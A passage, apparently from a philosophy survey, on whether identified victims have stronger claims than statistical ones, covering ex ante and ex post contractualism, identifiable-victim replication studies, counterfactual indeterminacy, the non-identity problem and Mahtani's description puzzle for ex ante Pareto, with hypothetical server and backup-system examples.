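Sophia Reibetanz Moreau raised a similar objection in 1998. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, which is certain to injure one of them. You can clear it, but going out in bad weather will give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. If we multiply the injury by each labourer's one-in-a-hundred chance of suffering it, each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may stay in bed. She thought it absurd that not knowing which labourer will be hurt could excuse you from clearing the mine.

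The philosopher Michael Otsuka developed the objection in three cases, and *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) adds a fourth. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government can stop it in two ways. In the first, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will lose a leg. The second puts forty million Californians at risk. In every version of the case, each Californian has, as far as anyone can tell, a one in forty million chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is one.

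| Case | What happens in California | Chance that somebody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one resident with a certain genetic predisposition | 100 per cent |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel drops a ball on one resident at random | 100 per cent |
| Guns | Forty million guns each have an independent one in forty million chance of firing | 63 per cent |
| Gas | There is a one in forty million chance that a gas kills everybody | 1 in 40 million |

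Ex ante contractualists who discount claims according to how likely the harm is, given what anyone can tell, must spare Bob's leg in all four cases. Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in Dust, where only our ignorance stops us from naming the person who will die. He thinks the same about Wheel, because the ball will kill someone just as real as Bob.

Steuwer agrees about Dust and disagrees about Wheel. In Dust somebody is already doomed. We can address a justification to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", who is one particular person with a 100 per cent risk of death, even though we don't know her name. Knowing her name, birthday or home town would tell us nothing more about why she has a complaint. In Wheel there is nobody like her to address before the wheel spins, because every Californian really does have an excellent chance of surviving. On this view, we should discount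 a complaint only when the harm is really a matter of chance, not when we just don't know who will suffer it. Steuwer would therefore reject the gene vaccine whether or not the doctors have lost the list, and accept the chancy one. On the server, Ann's complaint against the deletion of her folder would keep its full strength, while the complaints of the users whose disk will fail at random tonight would be discounted.

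Gas is meant as an objection to the ex post view. If Bob must lose a leg to prevent one expected death in Wheel, it seems that he must also lose it to prevent one expected death in Gas. But in Gas no Californian faces more than a one in forty million risk, so Bob's complaint can be outweighed only if we add together forty million tiny complaints, which we refused to do for the football viewers.

Steuwer also describes a pollutant that will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that gives each person an independent one in forty million risk of death. If the state government released it, someone would probably die, so ex post contractualists would forbid this. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, the chance of a death would be only 1 per cent, so the county government might be allowed to release it. If every county were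 that small, they could all release the chemical, and residents would face the same risks that the state was forbidden to impose.

It is less clear that the difference between doomed and luckless people matters so much. Steuwer defends its importance with a story, which may not be true, about a wartime air base where only one pilot in four survived his missions. The commanders could have raised the odds to one in two by sending half the pilots on one-way flights with heavier bombs and sparing the rest, but they refused. Steuwer thinks they were right, because the plan would have doomed half the pilots. But if a random draw picks who flies, every pilot has a real one-in-two chance of surviving before the draw. Steuwer answers with Frick's decomposition test, which requires each step of a plan to be justifiable to everyone at the time of that step. The plan fails this test when the loaded planes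 take off. Rejecting the plan is a serious loss, though, since twice as many pilots would have lived under it, and Thomson's workmen would say that the odds before the draw also matter.

Another worry is that if determinism is true, and earlier events settle everything, then everyone who dies was certain to die. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. Physics may settle how a coin will land, but no one can choose to flip a coin with a force of exactly 0.18345 newtons, so the toss is open at the level of things people can choose. This account is reasonable for coins, but it leaves unclear why an undetectable gene should count as settling a child's fate when the exact force on a coin doesn't count as settling the toss.

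### How many lives may one known person outweigh?

Giving priority to people who face certain death can mean saving fewer lives. In another of Frick's cases, a mining company can rescue Jones, who is trapped, or spend the money on safety measures that would cut the risk of a fatal accident for a hundred other miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The safety measures would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones. Jones obviously has a stronger claim than any one of the hundred miners, whose individual risk would fall by only two percentage points.

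Rüger points out that this argument favours Jones because he has the most to lose, not because we can identify him. It doesn't help with the hostages, who all have equal claims until somebody looks inside the boxes. Rüger adds that an ex post contractualist might rescue Jones too, since the safety measures have only about a 60 per cent chance of saving two or more people.

If there are a thousand other miners, saving Jones leads to twenty deaths on average. Frick admits that his theory goes too far in this case, and he corrects it by adding a separate moral concern for people's well-being. Rüger objects that ex post contractualists could repair their own theory in the same way, and that a theory has little value if another concern has to correct it whenever it gives the wrong answer.

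Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, presents a further problem for ex ante contractualism. A lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. You can save either all 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Ex ante contractualists must save Ted, because each New Yorker has only a one in 10,000 risk, which seems trivial beside certain death. Francis thinks this conclusion is plainly false, and most readers will agree. He also objects to Frick's correction. Its concern for well-being has to let 800 deaths outweigh one without letting any number of headaches outweigh a death. If somebody can spell out a concern that does this, it already gives the right answers without a separate priority for Ted.

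Steuwer defends much of this priority. In a version of Wheel with ten balls, he would still save Bob's leg and let ten Californians die. He argues that no individual Californian could insist that Bob lose a leg to remove a one in four million risk. Each of them would have to call an ambulance for Bob even if it carried a similar risk of skidding into them. He thinks describing the choice as ten lives against a leg is misleading because it already assumes the ex post view. Francis replies that millions of people face a small risk and several of them will die, so both descriptions are true. Steuwer would let the consequences override Bob's complaint if enough people would die, as many deontologists do with constraints, but he doesn't say how many.

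Francis also rejects the ex post view. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and the holder of the winning ticket will die. You can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. Ex post contractualists will stop the lottery, because somebody will almost certainly die. But if Bill, one of the ticket holders, were the only one, it would be fine to save the fingers, just as it is fine to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital even though the drive puts pedestrians at a tiny risk. Bill's own risk is the same in both cases, yet the ex post view lets the finger complaints count against his only when nobody else holds a ticket.

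The strength of a claim usually determines both whether it can be added to other claims and how much it adds. Francis proposes separating the two. We discount each New Yorker's claim for its improbability when we add the claims up, but because the harm at stake is death, the claims always qualify for adding when they compete with somebody else's death. The New Yorkers' claims then outweigh the single competing claim by 800 to one. Steuwer had already raised a difficult case for views of this kind. Suppose you can save either of two dying strangers, but saving one of them means calling an ambulance that puts a bystander at a tiny risk of death. If tiny risks of death always count, you are required to save the other stranger, and it is hard to believe that such a slight risk should settle who lives. Francis also has to address a problem with his own lottery. If the broken fingers count when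 Bill is alone, they seem to count when he isn't, and there are enough of them to outweigh one nearly certain death.

### Counting the harm and the risk

Suikkanen tries to keep the advantages of both views. People still make their complaints after the event, but they can complain about the risks they had to live with as well as the harms they suffered. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can object to the risk. If it does fire, Smith can also object to being shot, which is a more serious complaint.

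On this view, a child who gets the leg vaccine can complain of a paralysed leg and of living under a rule that made paralysis certain. A child who dies after the chancy vaccine can complain of dying and of a one in a thousand risk of death. If complaints about risk are strong enough, the paralysed child has more to complain about overall, and we may use the chancy vaccine. The view also explains why the known victims of the gene vaccine have a stronger complaint than those who die from the chancy one: the known victims were certain to die.

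Suikkanen leaves open how strong these complaints are, but we can use Rüger's scale to work out how strong they would have to be. Measured from full health, paralysis is a loss of 2 points and death a loss of 10. The expected burdens are 2 for the leg vaccine and 0.01 for the chancy vaccine. If a complaint about risk is *m* times the expected burden, the paralysed child's total is 2 + 2*m* and the dead child's is 10 + 0.01*m*. The first is larger only if *m* is more than about 4, which means a child would have to object over four times as strongly to having been certain to lose the use of a leg as to losing it. That is hard to accept, and Suikkanen allows that Smith's complaint about the risk may be much weaker than his complaint about being shot.

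### Someone who may not be there, and someone who has been hurt

Two 2025 papers in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* shift the debate away from whether the people at risk can be named. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) imagines a choice between firing a revolver once at a person, with one bullet somewhere in its six chambers, and destroying a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. Both options are equally likely to kill someone, but Zameska argues that an ex post contractualist must destroy the box. If somebody is inside, either choice is tragic but justifiable, because the two people have equally strong complaints. If the box is empty, firing the revolver puts a real person at risk without protecting anyone.

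On this account, identification matters only as evidence that there is a person to whom we owe a justification. That gives identified people no priority in the vaccine cases, where we know that the doomed children exist. But if the box has a one in six chance of holding a hundred people, the argument still seems to imply that you should destroy it, a harsh consequence that Zameska accepts as a problem for contractualism in general. A server agent that applied the argument literally would protect any folder with a confirmed owner before a shared archive on which a whole department might depend. It would be more sensible to treat doubt about whether anyone is there like any other doubt, and multiply the possible harm by its probability.

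Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers what happens once a statistical person is identified. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when a piece falls off an aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths, as Jeb does, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would compensate for the loss. The airlines could pay that sum to each person they injure, or they could pay everybody under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Before anyone is hurt, the two schemes have the same expected value for each person. If the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar, a person who judged only by expected value would prefer it. So an ex ante contractualist seems unable to object if the airline refuses to compensate Jeb after his injury because it has already paid him.

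Ex ante contractualists can answer that everyone has a duty to help Jeb once he is hurt. Endörfer replies that if this duty is worth $500,000 to Jeb, then ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage of not banning ordinary life. If the duty covers only a drive to the hospital, the view remains callous. Jeb's case gives some support to Bruno's suggestion that risk and harm call for different remedies. It also strengthens the argument for keeping backups, since every theory discussed here supports making the worst outcome less bad.

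### Does it matter that we know who it is?

Being identified does not matter in itself in any of these arguments. Jones has a strong claim because he will otherwise die, and in Dust a woman whom nobody can identify has a strong claim for the same reason. Identification alone seems an especially weak reason for public bodies to favour someone, because they can often decide how much to find out before they choose.

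Norman Daniels has suggested that the strength of a person's claim depends on how concentrated the risk is. Suppose there is only one dose of a drug. Alice will certainly die without it, but if she gets it, one of four other women will die. Each of those four would still have a three in four chance of surviving, which seems a reason to help Alice. But the same concern for sharing chances can favour people nobody can identify. Suppose five men will all die if you do nothing, and you can save either Anthony for certain or one of the other four, chosen at random. Choosing at random gives four men a chance of surviving instead of one. Fairness in distributing chances therefore supports helping Alice because of her odds, not because she is identified.

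In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Daniels says he initially thought the preference for identified victims could have no moral force. Arguments on both sides persuaded him that reasonable people can disagree. He considers this a problem for public policy because a health service must still decide how to spend its budget. The service could at least publish its rule for deciding before it knows whom the rule will hurt.

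### What people actually do

Many of these arguments appeal to what most people would think. Frick believes that giving priority to people like Jones fits a common intuition. Some critics, such as the psychologist Joshua Greene, accept that this preference is common and explain it as an emotional reaction to whoever is nearby. Psychologists call the tendency to give more to identified people the "identifiable victim effect."

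Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, tested a very weak form of identification. In a laboratory, people were more willing to compensate others for losing money if the losers had already been determined than if they were about to be. Participants learned nothing about the losers in either case. A field study of charitable giving had a similar result. The difference between the two laboratory conditions is close to the difference between the gene vaccine with a lost list and the chancy vaccine, but with small sums of money at stake instead of lives.

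Later evidence for the wider effect is poor, according to a signed peer review by the psychologist Gilad Feldman. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in people's responses. The three largest studies found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalysed the same studies, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results. It estimated a correlation of 0.002 and found that the data were about fifteen times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

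They also repeated a donation experiment from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), *Sympathy and callousness*, and found no effect. Identification explained 0.0 per cent of the variation, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, had reported that people give more to an identified victim when there is only one. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, tested this with 2,003 Americans and found no difference in giving between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one. Neither replication used Small and Loewenstein's design, so the finding about losers who have already been determined needs a separate test.

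Philosophers can no longer assume that the preference is a fact about human morality that any good theory must explain. If people have no general bias towards identified victims, critics will also find it harder to dismiss a judgement about Jones as a symptom of that bias.

Donations are only indirect evidence of what people think about claims. Someone may give ten dollars each to a named girl and an anonymous hospital fund and still think the girl has the stronger claim when forced to choose. The experiments mostly vary names, photographs and ages, whereas Frick and Steuwer care about how likely a particular person is to die. A null result doesn't undermine their arguments about Clara and the doomed Californian, because those arguments depend on judgements about particular cases rather than on how much people give. The null result is a bigger problem for anyone designing an AI system to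 favour identified people on the ground that its users do. There is very little evidence that users do, and whether language models show the effect is a separate question.

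## Is anyone wronged if no victim could ever be named?

The debate about vaccines and comets concerns how strong an unknown person's claim is. It assumes that somebody has the claim, even if only a test or the passage of time could show who. Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, starts with cases where it is obvious who has the claim. If I feed you contaminated meat, ignore your distress call or steal your things, I do wrong, and you are the person I wrong. Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone*, calls such relations bipolar, and quotes Leibniz's remark that Paris loves, and by that very fact Helen is loved. Likewise, my wronging you is one fact about two people. It is hard to see how that fact could exist if nothing in the world settles who the second person is.

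### When nothing settles who would have been spared

Suppose you put a coin back in your pocket without tossing it. Nothing about the coin, your hand or the room makes it true that it would have landed heads, or true that it would have landed tails, so knowing more about them wouldn't settle the question. As with Steuwer's coin, this holds even if physics determines every actual toss, because "if you had tossed it" leaves open how hard you would have tossed it. Philosophers call this counterfactual indeterminacy, and it is the subject of Hare's 2015 chapter, *Statistical People and Counterfactual Indeterminacy*.

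The faulty disk that will destroy one user's files at random tonight is a case of this kind. If the server agent replaces the disk this afternoon, everybody's files survive, and we can't truly say of any particular user that the agent saved their files. Ann's case is different because sparing folder 17 saves her work, even if nobody ever finds out that the folder was hers.

In *The normative significance of identifiability*, Żuradzki (2018) uses "statistical" only for people in cases like the disk, and calls someone in Ann's position "unidentifiable" if nobody will ever be able to trace her. He thinks that after a mass vaccination there may be no fact about who would have died without it. He also quotes a similar claim that drugs for high blood pressure prevent deaths, but nobody can tell, before or after treatment, which patients they save.

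Objectivists hold that if a drug would kill Bea, that fact counts against giving it to her even if her doctor can't know it. With the disk, there is no such fact about any particular person, so even an adviser who knew everything could not name a victim. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, argues that objective "oughts" can differ in such situations, since what an all-knowing and well-meaning being would want you to do may not be what you have most reason to do.

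Khoo (2022), in *No fact of the middle*, argues against the view that there is always a fact about what would have happened, even if nobody could discover it. On that view, Khoo says, our ignorance of such facts would often leave us unable to tell whether regret is fitting, in cases where we clearly can tell.

### A hundred people lose their files

If the agent leaves the disk alone and it destroys Ben's files, Ben has a simple complaint, because nobody would have lost anything with a new disk. His complaint is harder to state when the safer option was risky too. Suppose an AI system runs backups for a million accounts. On a careful setting, each account has a 90 in a million chance of losing its files during the year. On a cheaper setting, the chance is 100 in a million. The system picks the cheaper setting and a hundred people lose their files, including Ben. That is about ten more than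 would be expected on the careful setting, but no fact determines which ten of the hundred lost their files because of the system's choice.

Ben can point out that the careful setting would have given him a 99.991 per cent chance of keeping his files. But about ninety other people would have lost theirs under that setting, and each could have said that the cheap setting would have given them a 99.99 per cent chance. Almost every victim of either setting would probably have escaped under the other, so we can't tell from this complaint which choice was wrong.

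The example is awkward for the most common philosophical account of harm, on which an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are as chancy as our best theories suggest, then on the standard approach to counterfactuals, the value of any event for a person is indeterminate, ranging from terrible harm to great benefit. Adam Wingårdh, whose paper is the subject of LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), thinks most objections to the account have limited force because they concern special cases. Peet and Pitcovski's objection, however, would apply to nearly everything that happens to anyone.

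Consequentialists have a version of the same problem. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, examines the familiar claim that the right act is the one with the best consequences, perhaps until the end of history. To compare acts this way, we need facts about what would have followed from acts that nobody performed. A consequentialist can avoid the problem by comparing expected consequences, because the chances of each outcome are definite even when the outcome itself isn't.

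A rule against doing harm can give bad advice when no victim could be named. *The Application Matters* (2026), a blog post about medical ethics and statistics, describes someone who must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun but may switch to one with seven chambers. Switching improves the odds of survival. But if we treat the two guns' outcomes as independent, there is a 5 in 42 chance (5/6 × 1/7) that the player would have survived the first gun but dies by the second, and a 6 in 42 chance that switching saves the player. A "do no harm" rule that counts a death caused as more than 1.2 times as bad as a death prevented will therefore recommend keeping the six-chamber gun, even though it is more dangerous.

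### Hare's two rules

Hare thinks indeterminacy can matter when we choose whom to help. According to Żuradzki, Hare defends two rules that apply when other things are equal. The first is to concentrate good effects, so that we do something very good for one person rather than something fairly good for each of four. The second is to spread bad effects out. We can apply these rules to the earlier cases of Alice, who will die unless she gets a drug that one of four other women needs, and Anthony, one of five men who will all die if we do nothing. For the rules to apply, it must be a matter of chance which of the other four would benefit.

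| | If we save the named person | If we save one of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Very good for Alice, very bad for the woman who dies | Raises each woman's chance of survival from 3/4 to 1, very bad for Alice |
| Anthony | Very good for Anthony, takes a 1/4 chance of survival from each of four men | Very good for the man who survives, very bad for Anthony |

If we save one of the other women, we cannot say of any woman that she would have died without our help. We have done something moderately good for each of four people, so the first rule favours saving Alice. The second rule favours saving Anthony, because doing so does nothing very bad to any particular man. Fair distribution of chances also favoured saving Alice, but it counted against saving Anthony.

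Żuradzki objects that the distinction is arbitrary. On Hare's view, we have an extra reason to use a vaccine if it fails by chance, but not if it fails in carriers of an undetectable gene. That won't trouble Steuwer, who draws a similar line between doomed and luckless people. Żuradzki's more serious objection is that Hare's rules do little more than break ties, because Hare accepts that two statistical people have a stronger claim to our help than one identified person, other things being equal. A health service or a software agent will rarely face an exact tie.

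### Wrong without a victim

The simplest response to the backup case is that choosing the cheap setting is wrong but wrongs nobody. The saving wasn't worth ten people's files, whoever those people would have been. Otsuka, in *Risking Life and Limb*, gives the best argument that we don't need to identify the victims. He would discount complaints against a harm by the chance that *someone* will suffer it, not by the chance that any particular person will. The case for preventing the greater harm then holds even if we don't know who the victim is, and Otsuka thinks it also holds when there is no fact about who the victim would be.

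This gets the decision right, but it is unclear whose complaint we are discounting. No single account holder faces more than a small risk, and although someone will almost certainly suffer a loss, it is no particular person's loss until it happens. If we say that the complaint is only a way of describing how bad the loss would be, we lose Scanlon's reason for refusing to add up the football viewers' annoyance, which was that no viewer suffers the total. This is a problem for contractualists, though not for people who are willing to add up small losses.

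### Everyone who ran the risk

Another answer is that the system wrongs all million account holders by putting their files at an unjustified risk. Each holder's risk rises by 10 in a million, which is a definite fact even though the identity of the ten isn't. Risk alone also seems enough to wrong a person. In Suikkanen's example of Russian roulette, Smith can object even though the gun doesn't fire.

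It is harder to say what Smith has lost. The philosopher Ben Saunders, whom Żuradzki quotes, thinks the chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, since almost everyone would rather have some chance than none. Hare replies that living is what matters, and that a good chance of living does me little good if I die, just as a bad chance does me little harm if I live. Many theories also tie the strength of a right to how much its holder would suffer if someone violated it, which would give Smith a very weak right. It is easier to argue that the roulette player wrongs Smith by showing contempt, since disrespect can wrong a person without harming them. Hare's list of ways to wrong someone includes brazenly discounting their opinions.

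Contempt fits the roulette player better than the backup system. An extra risk of one in 100,000 is much like the risks that careful drivers impose on pedestrians, and nobody thinks a careful driver wrongs everyone she passes. The cheap setting is unreasonable because a million people face the risk together. Each person's complaint therefore depends on the presence of the others, and Frick used Clara's case to criticise the ex post view for this same feature.

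Lawyers have worried about a similar spread of victims. In 1924, a railway guard at a Long Island station pushed a passenger onto a moving train and knocked a package from his hands. The package contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf far down the platform. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that the railway owed her nothing because the guard could not have foreseen any danger to her. In his dissent, William Andrews wrote that a negligent act wrongs everyone who was or might have been within the radius of danger. On a broad reading of this remark, as Lewinsohn points out in *‘I Didn’t Know It Was You’*, someone who drives recklessly through a city wrongs a lighthouse keeper hundreds of miles away, yet it would be odd for the keeper to demand an apology.

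### Whoever turns out to be there

Lewinsohn reconstructs Cardozo's position as a rule he calls Danger Zone. If I should know that my act creates an unreasonable risk for people with some property, such as being in a certain building at noon tomorrow, then I owe it to everyone who will in fact have that property not to act. Suppose I have excellent evidence that Hector will be in the building and Bertha will be across town. I act anyway, and Bertha turns up instead of Hector. The rule implies that I have wronged Bertha and not Hector. Courts would clearly agree, and they would not accept "I couldn't have known you'd be there" as a defence.

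An agent can owe a duty of this kind to people it isn't acquainted with. It needs only to know that its act endangers people in a certain position, such as those whose files are on a certain disk. A user whose existence the agent never suspected can be one of them. Someone who thinks, as Setiya does, that rights require personal acquaintance will have trouble explaining Bertha's claim.

It is hard to say which roles count. Counting "the person harmed" would make the rule useless for Cardozo's purpose. The guard could foresee that his push might harm somebody, and Palsgraf was somebody it harmed, so she would have a claim after all. Lewinsohn therefore excludes being harmed from the danger-making properties. That leaves properties such as location, and people have no special interest in avoiding harm in one place rather than another. Two people may have had the same chance of being in the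 building, and the explosion may injure both, yet only the one inside has a claim. Lewinsohn concludes that neither people's interests nor the agent's disregard for them can explain the boundary. He thinks the boundary comes from social practices of holding people to account, and that we should judge it as we judge other practices.

This answer will disappoint anyone who hoped that rights would explain who may claim, but it is workable. An operator can state before anything goes wrong that everyone whose files were on the affected disks may claim, and courts or regulators can criticise that boundary if it is too narrow.

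Describing people by role cannot identify the ten whom the careful setting would have spared. "Whoever lost files" covers a hundred people, and "whoever would have kept their files under the careful setting" picks out nobody in particular. Otsuka's way of counting seems to explain best why the cheap setting is wrong, though a role can still determine who is entitled to something afterwards. Explaining why the setting is wrong need not settle who is entitled to something, or the reverse.

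### When the act settles who will exist

In the backup case, people have lost something, but we can't say which of them the careful setting would have spared. In the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous, we can identify the person, who seems to have lost nothing. Setiya's patient, who could wait two months to conceive, faces a similar choice. In the version Johansson discusses, Wilma doesn't wait, and has Will instead of a happier child, Liam. Her choice seems wrong, but Will can't say that waiting would have been better for him.

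Katz traces the problem to narrow person-affecting principles, which judge an act by how it harms or wrongs an identifiable individual. That individual then has a personal complaint. Will has no such complaint, and neither does Liam, who doesn't exist. Tomlin (2022), in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem*, calls the result an impersonal loss, in which someone comes to exist with less well-being than another person would have had in their place.

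We could simplify matters by counting only people who actually exist. Bax defends such a view in *What is Moral Actualism*, where an act's moral status depends on how its outcome compares with the alternatives for the people who exist given that act. Hare (2007) argues in *Voices from another world* that such views make an act's status depend on whether you perform it. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be nothing but pain. If they have the child, this is terrible for someone who exists, so they have acted wrongly. If they don't, there is no child whose interests count, so it seems they were free to have it.

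Hare proposes that we count what is good for whoever occupies a role. The sentence "Waiting would have been better for Wilma's child" is false if it is about Will, but true if it is about whoever is Wilma's child, which philosophers call the *de dicto* reading. Similarly, a head teacher can truthfully say that things have improved for first-year pupils, although none of last year's pupils are still in first year. People do seem to care about others in this way. A couple may save money for their first child years before conceiving, when there is no particular child yet.

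This gives Wilma a reason to wait, but it doesn't give Will a grievance. He can say that the role of Wilma's child went to someone less happy than it might have, but he benefited because it went to him. It is also unclear which role should matter when a child fills several. The same child may be Wilma's first child, her only child and the last child on the street, and different choices may be better for whoever fills each role.

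The descendants of people who suffered a historic injustice might not have existed without it, so they can't easily say that it left them worse off. Herstein (2012) argues that they can still suffer harm as members of a wronged group, and that this can justify a claim for redress. The argument is stronger for peoples and communities with a shared history than for a hundred strangers who happened to use the same backup service. In *On the Human Right to Health*, Cohen (2018) asks a related question about who holds that right, and considers both statistical lives and people whose existence depends on our choices.

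An AI system used by enough people will create non-identity cases without anyone intending it. If a calendar assistant changes which evenings millions of couples spend together, it will affect which children they conceive. None of those children can complain that the assistant should have arranged things differently, unless it leaves them with lives not worth living.

### Who gets the apology?

Ordinarily, the victims of a wrong can forgive it, resent it or demand that the wrongdoer put it right, and other people can't do this for them. The backup system left a hundred people with losses, about ten of which were avoidable, and exposed a million people to a slightly higher risk.

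If the apology is for the risk, as Bruno suggests, the operator owes it to all one million account holders. Most will find it strange to receive a letter about an extra risk of one in 100,000 that never affected them. The operator could publish a general statement and write personally to the hundred. It can truthfully tell each of them that it ran the backups less safely than it should have, but it can't truthfully tell Ben that his loss was one of the avoidable ones.

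Compensation is easier to divide. Suppose lost files are worth $1,000 to each person. Ten avoidable losses then come to $10,000. The operator could divide that sum in either of two ways, or it could spend more and cover every loss in full:

- one cent to every account holder, which is trivial to most people and leaves Ben with almost nothing;
- $100 to each of the hundred who lost files, so that everyone recovers a tenth;
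- $1,000 to each of the hundred, at a cost of $100,000, or ten times the harm that the cheap setting can be expected to cause.

The $100 payments match the system's responsibility most closely, but full payment is simpler and kinder to Ben. Endörfer's objection to paying people in advance counts heavily against the one-cent scheme. If the logs show that a particular loss came from skipping a step that the careful setting would have included, the operator should pay that person in full, because the loss is no longer indeterminate.

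Nobody can ask the people who will lose their files for consent, since before the event no particular people fit that description. The system could ask everyone, but among a million people at least one is likely to refuse, and if one setting covers all the accounts, that refusal would block even a change that was good for everybody. The problem largely disappears if each account can have its own setting. The system could then offer the cheap backups at a lower price and let people choose, and Ben would at least have accepted the risk himself. If the setting must be shared, agreement from the operator, who stands to save money, does not replace the users' consent.

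Spreading a loss across a large population also makes it unlikely that anyone will object. Suppose 100 people in a million lose their files, when the usual number is 90. Each assumes these things happen, and no one notices the ten extra losses. The excess shows up only in the totals, so someone other than the victims has to track the number of losses.

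## Can the right choice depend on how the people are described?

If the backup operator lists its million users by account number, each of them runs a tiny extra risk. But it can also describe a hundred of the same people as "the users who will lose their files", and under that description they are certain to lose them. Anna Mahtani argued in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. Ex ante Pareto, ex ante contractualism and the case for pushing the lever all rely on those prospects being the same under every description.

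### Ann, Bea and the gene

Suppose Ann and Bea are now patients at a clinic, and exactly one of them carries a certain gene. Nobody has tested them, and each is equally likely to be the carrier. The clinic can treat both or neither. Treatment would make the carrier 10 points better off and the other woman 4 points worse off.

| Description | Chance of gaining 10 | Chance of losing 4 | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
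| Ann | 1/2 | 1/2 | +3 |
| Bea | 1/2 | 1/2 | +3 |
| The carrier | 1 | 0 | +10 |
| The non-carrier | 0 | 1 | −4 |

The first two rows and the last two rows list the same two women. When they are listed by name, treatment improves each woman's prospect, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. The doctor has no new information when they are listed by genetic status, but the principle no longer favours treatment because one woman, described that way, is sure to lose.

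In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani traces the puzzle to the philosopher Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks called one bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and another in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both were the planet Venus, but someone who didn't know this could rationally believe something about Hesperus and not about Phosphorus. Similarly, the doctor can assign different probabilities to outcomes for Ann and for the non-carrier, and so calculate a different prospect for each, even if they are the same woman, as long as she doesn't know that they are.

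The two lists conflict even when both give prospects rather than certain outcomes. Suppose the benefit and the side effect each occur only nine times in ten. The expected value is then +9 for the carrier, −3.6 for the non-carrier, and +2.7 each for Ann and Bea.

### Which rules are affected

The puzzle affects rules that depend on what each person can expect. Besides ex ante Pareto, Mahtani mentions rules that favour giving people equal prospects, rules that combine prospects with outcomes, and theories of competing claims such as Frick's. The puzzle doesn't affect utilitarianism, because the expected total is +6 on either list. It also doesn't affect rules about how people actually end up, because if Ann is the non-carrier, she ends up 4 points worse off however she is described.

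Ex ante contractualists let the villain shoot at the last of the 26 boxes because each hostage, identified by name, was unlikely to be inside. But one of the hostages can also be described as "the hostage in the last box", and under that description the person faces certain death. Harman's name "Sam", for the passenger in the gorilla suit, is short for the same sort of description.

The obvious remedy is to choose the description that matters morally, as Steuwer did when he referred to the doomed Californian by her genetic predisposition. Mahtani objects that deciding which characteristics are relevant is already a moral choice. People found ex ante Pareto attractive because it seemed to require no such choice, only concern for each person's prospects, taken separately.

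Banning contrived descriptions doesn't help either. Suppose a coin has rolled under the sofa and we haven't seen how it landed. We can define "the F" as Chris if it landed heads and Dom if it landed tails. That description sounds artificial, but we could give the same person an ordinary name, Frank. Someone who had looked under the sofa could then show us photographs of Frank and tell us stories about Frank, until we knew more about Frank than about anyone we call Chris.

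### Any list, or every list

Mahtani allows any list, as long as the decision-maker knows that each person appears on it exactly once. She then considers two ways to complete the principle.

Ex ante Pareto becomes far too permissive if a policy counts as better for everyone whenever it improves everyone's prospects on at least *one* such list. Suppose the clinic has done the test and knows that treatment will help Ann and harm Bea. Using the coin under the sofa, we can describe one patient as "Ann if heads, Bea if tails" and the other as "Bea if heads, Ann if tails". Each expects +3, so a treatment known to harm Bea counts as better for everyone. Mahtani shows that in nearly all realistic cases we can find descriptions that spread the expected total evenly, which makes ex ante Pareto, on this reading, just utilitarianism. For example, if six people expect 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, an unseen die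 roll gives us six descriptions, each with an expected benefit of 2.

She prefers to require an improvement on *every* list. One possible description is "whoever comes off worst from the policy", with some arbitrary rule for breaking ties. Nobody picked out by another description can expect to do worse than this person, so a policy that raises the expected total passes if and only if this person doesn't expect to lose. The gene treatment fails because the non-carrier expects −4. Pushing the lever in Opaque Footbridge fails because whoever is in the suitcase on the bridge expects to lose. A risky policy can still pass if everyone is sure to win or lose together. An example is a gamble that gives Ann and Bea both 9 points or both nothing, when the alternative is 4 points each.

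The revised principle gives little guidance on most other gambles. In one of Mahtani's examples, Martha can have a sure 4 points or an even chance of 9 or 0, which is worth 4.5 on average. Neil will have 15 points whatever she gets. The gamble seems better for Martha and no different for Neil, but the principle doesn't favour it, because it is worse for the person who is Neil if the gamble would succeed and Martha if it would fail. That person expects 7.5 points from the gamble and 9.5 from the safe option. The principle would favour the gamble if Neil didn't exist.

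Mahtani thinks this helps egalitarians, whose critics had accused them of violating ex ante Pareto in such cases. It looks more like a reason to think the requirement is too strict, because whether Martha should take a gamble that affects only her surely can't depend on whether Neil exists.
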